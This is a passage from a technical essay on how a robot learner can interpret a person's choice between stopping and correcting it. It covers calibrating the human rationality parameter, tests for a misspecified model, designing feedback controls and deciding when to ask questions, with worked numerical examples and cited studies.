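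| Probability that she picks at random | Factor if β₀ is otherwise 1 | Factor if β₀ is otherwise 5 | Upper limit for any β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 149 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 17 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.96 | 3 |

The limit exists because someone who picks at random half the time uses each of two channels at least a quarter of the time, whatever she wants. If the learner allows for even a little random choice, a single press can't make it nearly certain of what she wants.

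Uncertainty about β₀ gives less protection against habit. When a person presses the switch on five runs because it is nearest to her, a learner that is sure β₀ = 1 takes this as evidence for A at about 190 to 1. A learner that starts undecided between 0 and 1 still arrives at 9 to 1 and becomes 81% confident that she chooses by results, because five presses in a row are more probable from someone with preferences A who chooses by results than from someone who chooses at random. The learner needs to consider habit as a possible explanation. If it assigns a 10% prior probability to her always using the switch, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1.

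### Why the learner needs situations with known answers

A single choice reveals almost nothing about β₀. In the example, choosing the switch raises the probability of β₀ = 1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. The switch was a good choice if A is true and a poor one if B is true, so the learner can't judge how well she chose without knowing what she wants.

More data leaves a further ambiguity. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, infer rewards and the reliability of individual workers from the workers' comparisons of pairs of items. In their model, worker s prefers item w to item l with probability

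P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βₛ · (r_w − r_l))).

The predictions depend only on the product of reliability and reward difference. If every reward doubles and every β halves, the predictions stay the same, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale of the rewards. The same is true of the meta-choice formula if β₀ halves along with the other βs. Shejole and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to a standard size by convention. This doesn't affect which item or behaviour ranks best, but a β₀ estimated on one reward scale can't be reused on another without adjustment.

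Outside information can fix the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the value of a chatbot's answer varies around an average r with a spread s. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine r and s, but that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer can. The labels record whether the answer is better than a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of "yes", and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

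s = (τ₂ − τ₁) ÷ (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of labels put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then r = 1 and s = 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then r is still 1 but s is 2. The labels in the experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so any mistakes in those labels also carry over to the method's estimates.

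For the choice of channel, the equivalent would be practice runs in which the person plays for known rewards. Suppose she earns 2 points when the robot reaches the goal and loses 1 for each lava tile, as in hypothesis B. She should then correct the robot in 73% of runs if β₀ = 1 and in 50% if she picks at random. After ten practice runs, the learner can return to the real task with a better idea of β₀:

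| Corrections in ten practice runs | Probability that β₀ = 1 | Factor from her next choice of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.26 |

The practice should include runs where switching the robot off earns more than correcting it. Otherwise, someone who corrects the robot out of habit would seem to be very good at choosing between the two.

This is a proposal, because nobody appears to have calibrated β₀ with real people. People may also choose more carefully when they play for points than when they supervise a robot at home.

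### Estimating reliability for each channel and person

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tried this kind of calibration within channels. They estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops by having simulated people give five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. The average error in the estimated β was about 0.05 to 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback.

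They also simulated people whose mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. One was short-sighted and overly influenced by the most extreme moment of a route. Regret was scaled so that 0 matches a learner that knows the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour. With this person, a learner that assumed β = 1 had a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, and using a perfect model of the person's biases reduced it to 0.05. But fitting β didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about what would happen, and it barely helped with stops from a short-sighted person.

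Ghosal and colleagues had seven people each give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They tested the learner on each reward function with β fitted to the other four. Fitting β was especially useful when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a wrong β then affected both what it requested and how it interpreted the answers.

These estimates matter for meta-choice even though they aren't estimates of β₀, because the value of correcting the robot depends on how well the person is likely to do it.

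Calibration takes time, so it should start with the channels where a wrong β does most harm. Simulations by Baur and colleagues suggest that these are not always obvious. Misjudging only the reliability of demonstrations left their combined learner with 38% of its performance in one grid and 50% in another. That was about as bad as having the wrong model of all four kinds of feedback, even though the learner had received just one demonstration alongside hundreds of other pieces of feedback.

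Shejole and colleagues remove the need for known rewards by using a crowd. Their method alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating each worker's reliability. A worker who often disagrees with the current reward estimates gets a lower β, so their comparisons count for less in the next reward estimate. In their tests, the method was robust to large numbers of workers who clicked at random. However, it depends on many people judging the same items by the same standard. A household robot may have only one owner, and a crowd with varied tastes would make someone with unusual preferences look unreliable.

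Reliability can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. They then set

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β reaches one half and k determines how sharply it falls. They tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with this variable β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. Models trained with a fixed β did so only about 1.7% of the time, far below the 42.4% of the original model.

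The gains depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. For the 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most 1 percentage point. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI system decides when to discount what people said they preferred.

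A learner could similarly lower β₀ when someone seems startled or tired. But a judge of channel choices would be harder to check. The questions used by Horter and colleagues have correct answers that don't depend on the person's tastes, whereas the best channel for her depends on the preferences the learner is trying to infer.

### Testing whether any preference fits

Jeon, Milli and Dragan suggested that a learner might notice a bad assumption when no reward function explains a person's choices well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built such a test for feedback within a channel. Their learner estimates β together with the reward weights instead of fixing it. A reward function that explains the person's behaviour gets a high β, so if β is low for all of them, the learner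 concludes that its model is missing something.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the learner had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct reward function. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the learner had no feature for, β was low for every reward function.

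For corrections, the learner compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. A much harder push suggests that she was trying to change something else. The learner then scales down its update:

new weights = old weights − α · p · (change in features),

where α is the size of a normal update and p is the probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. At p = 1 it learns as usual, and at p = 0 it learns nothing.

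In a study with 12 participants, this learner had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β when people corrected the angle of the cup and the learner had no feature for it. When both learners had the relevant feature, they performed about equally well. But to calibrate the test, Bobu and colleagues first had to collect corrections for which they knew whether the learner had the right feature.

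Nobody appears to have applied such a test to the choice of channel, but it could work in the same way. The learner would compare how well its best reward function predicts the person's choices with how well a coin toss does. If the person who always uses the switch out of habit does so five times in the original layout, those choices have a probability of 0.27 under A with β₀ = 1 but only 0.03 under a coin toss, so hypothesis A seems to fit very well. But if she also uses the switch five times in a layout where the better correction avoids the lava and the worse one crosses one tile, A fits much less well, because a person with preferences A would use it there only 31% of the time. All ten choices together have a probability of about 1 in 1,270 under A and 1 in 1,024 under a coin toss. Because the coin toss now predicts her choices slightly better, the learner should drop the evidence from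 the choice of channel and keep only the literal reading of each press.

The test worked only because the layouts differed. Even varied situations can't expose a wrong reward function that fits the feedback well. Bobu and colleagues ran into this problem when participants started from a different position. Some who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it far from the laptop, so the learner inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

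Effort can mislead a learner of channel choices in the same way. Suppose the person has preferences B, with the goal worth 2, but finds pushing the arm a nuisance that costs her 1.5 points. A learner that ignores effort might consider a hypothesis under which the goal is worth only 0.5. The two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour:

| | Uses the switch when every correction crosses lava | Uses the switch when a correction can avoid lava |
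|---|---|---|
| The goal is worth 2 and pushing costs 1.5 | 62% | 38% |
| The goal is worth 0.5 and pushing costs nothing | 64% | 40% |

Every correction takes effort and reaches the goal, so a person's dislike of pushing looks like indifference to the goal. The learner would pass its own test and then leave the robot standing in front of a single lava tile, although the person would gladly have it cross. Telling the two explanations apart by frequency alone would take thousands of runs, so measuring or reducing the effort is more practical.

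The test can also raise false alarms. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the model's ideal route went straight down, so single demonstrations seemed poorly explained even though the learner had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues note that the learner can't tell from a low β whether it lacks the right reward function or has a poor model of how people behave. Both problems are reasons for caution, but they need different fixes.

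Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that a close fit to behaviour didn't guarantee the right reward function either. The Boltzmann formula could closely match the behaviour of an extremely short-sighted person, but it did so about equally well with many different reward functions.

### Designing the channels

A designer can also change the controls so that people's choices come closer to what the model assumes, most simply by making the channels take similar effort. If pushing the arm and pressing the switch each take 1.5 points of effort, effort cancels out of the comparison and the factor from the choice of channel remains 2.86. If only pushing takes that effort, the factor is about 1.5. The designer should even out the effort by making corrections easier, because an emergency switch that takes as much effort as pushing a heavy robot arm would be dangerous. Sumers and colleagues shortened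 a menu in their mushroom experiment for a similar reason, but they didn't compare it with a longer one, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the shorter menu made.

People also need to know what each control does. A robot could let a new owner try its controls, or show her the path a push would produce before she commits to it. The closest evidence comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which describes attempts to make people's comparisons fit the model a learner assumes. Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game and then chose between pairs of routes. The researchers encouraged some to judge a route by the points collected along it, and others by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones.

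Displaying the relevant figure next to each route made people's choices fit the intended model better, in groups of about 40 people. Training people to work out the figure themselves also improved the fit, in groups of 10. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not others. The display isn't practical outside an experiment because it requires the true rewards, which the learner is trying to find out.

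The effects of training didn't always carry over to a different game. The choices of participants trained to count points still fitted the model they had been taught better than untrained people's choices did, but this wasn't true of those trained to look for missed opportunities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game was too tiring. In the original game, training people to count points also made their choices more predictable, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. A designer who teaches people to choose channels by their results should therefore check what the learner infers, as well as whether people follow the lesson.

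A button for "this is fine" would help distinguish approval from absence. In the earlier example without such a button, with a 90% chance that the person was watching, her silence favoured approval by 6.6 to 1. With the button, suppose she behaves as follows when she is watching:

| | If she approves | If she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "this is fine" | 60% | 3% |
| Stays silent | 35% | 2% |
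| Intervenes | 5% | 95% |

Pressing the button favours approval by 20 to 1, however often she looks away. Her silence becomes weaker evidence of approval, at 3.5 to 1, because some people who approve now press the button instead of staying silent.

All the dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' studies had a key for praise, so the studies can't show how much such a key adds. The button should also be optional. If the machine waits until someone presses it, people will press it to get on with their work, and it will become another permission prompt that they approve without reading.

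### Deciding when to ask

If the learner still can't tell what a choice of channel means, it can ask. Jeon and colleagues suggest requesting the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain, which is the average of

ln(P(c | r) ÷ P(c))

over the possible reward functions r and answers c. An answer has a high information gain if its probability differs a good deal between reward functions that the learner considers plausible.

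But an answer can be informative without being useful. Suppose the person gave the better correction yesterday, sending the robot over one lava tile. A learner that is undecided between β₀ = 0 and β₀ = 1 gives B a probability of 0.58. Today the robot can cross one lava tile to the goal, which is worth −1 under A and 1 under B, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. On another day it has a route without lava, worth 1 under A and 2 under B.

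| The robot's options | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after a truthful answer | Most that a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross one tile or stay | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Take the lava-free route or stay | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

(The first row doesn't sum exactly because of rounding.) The answer provides the same information on both days. But when there is a lava-free route, the robot should take it under either hypothesis, so it has no reason to interrupt her for that decision.

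When the only route crosses a tile, what the robot does depends on how the learner interprets yesterday's correction. A literal learner gives A a probability of 0.55 and leaves the robot where it is. A learner that assumes β₀ = 1 gives B a probability of 0.72 and sends the robot across. The learner should ask her a question if the time and annoyance to her amount to less than 0.42 points. If her answer would be right only 90% of the time, asking is worth about 0.32 points. It's worth more if the same answer will guide many later runs.

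Overreading the choice of channel can also stop the learner from asking questions. If it assumes β₀ = 5, it gives A a probability of 0.003 after yesterday's correction, so a question seems worth almost nothing. But that confidence comes entirely from the assumed β₀, which the question could have helped to check.

The experiments on requesting feedback tested which demonstrations or comparisons a learner should request, but not whether it should ask someone why she stopped a robot instead of correcting it. People may not know why they made that choice, or may come up with a plausible reason afterwards. Asking what the robot should do next, such as "Shall I cross one tile or wait here?", doesn't require them to explain their choice.

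A learner that asks about every ambiguous press may also get less reliable answers by the time it has an important question. In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many permission prompts.
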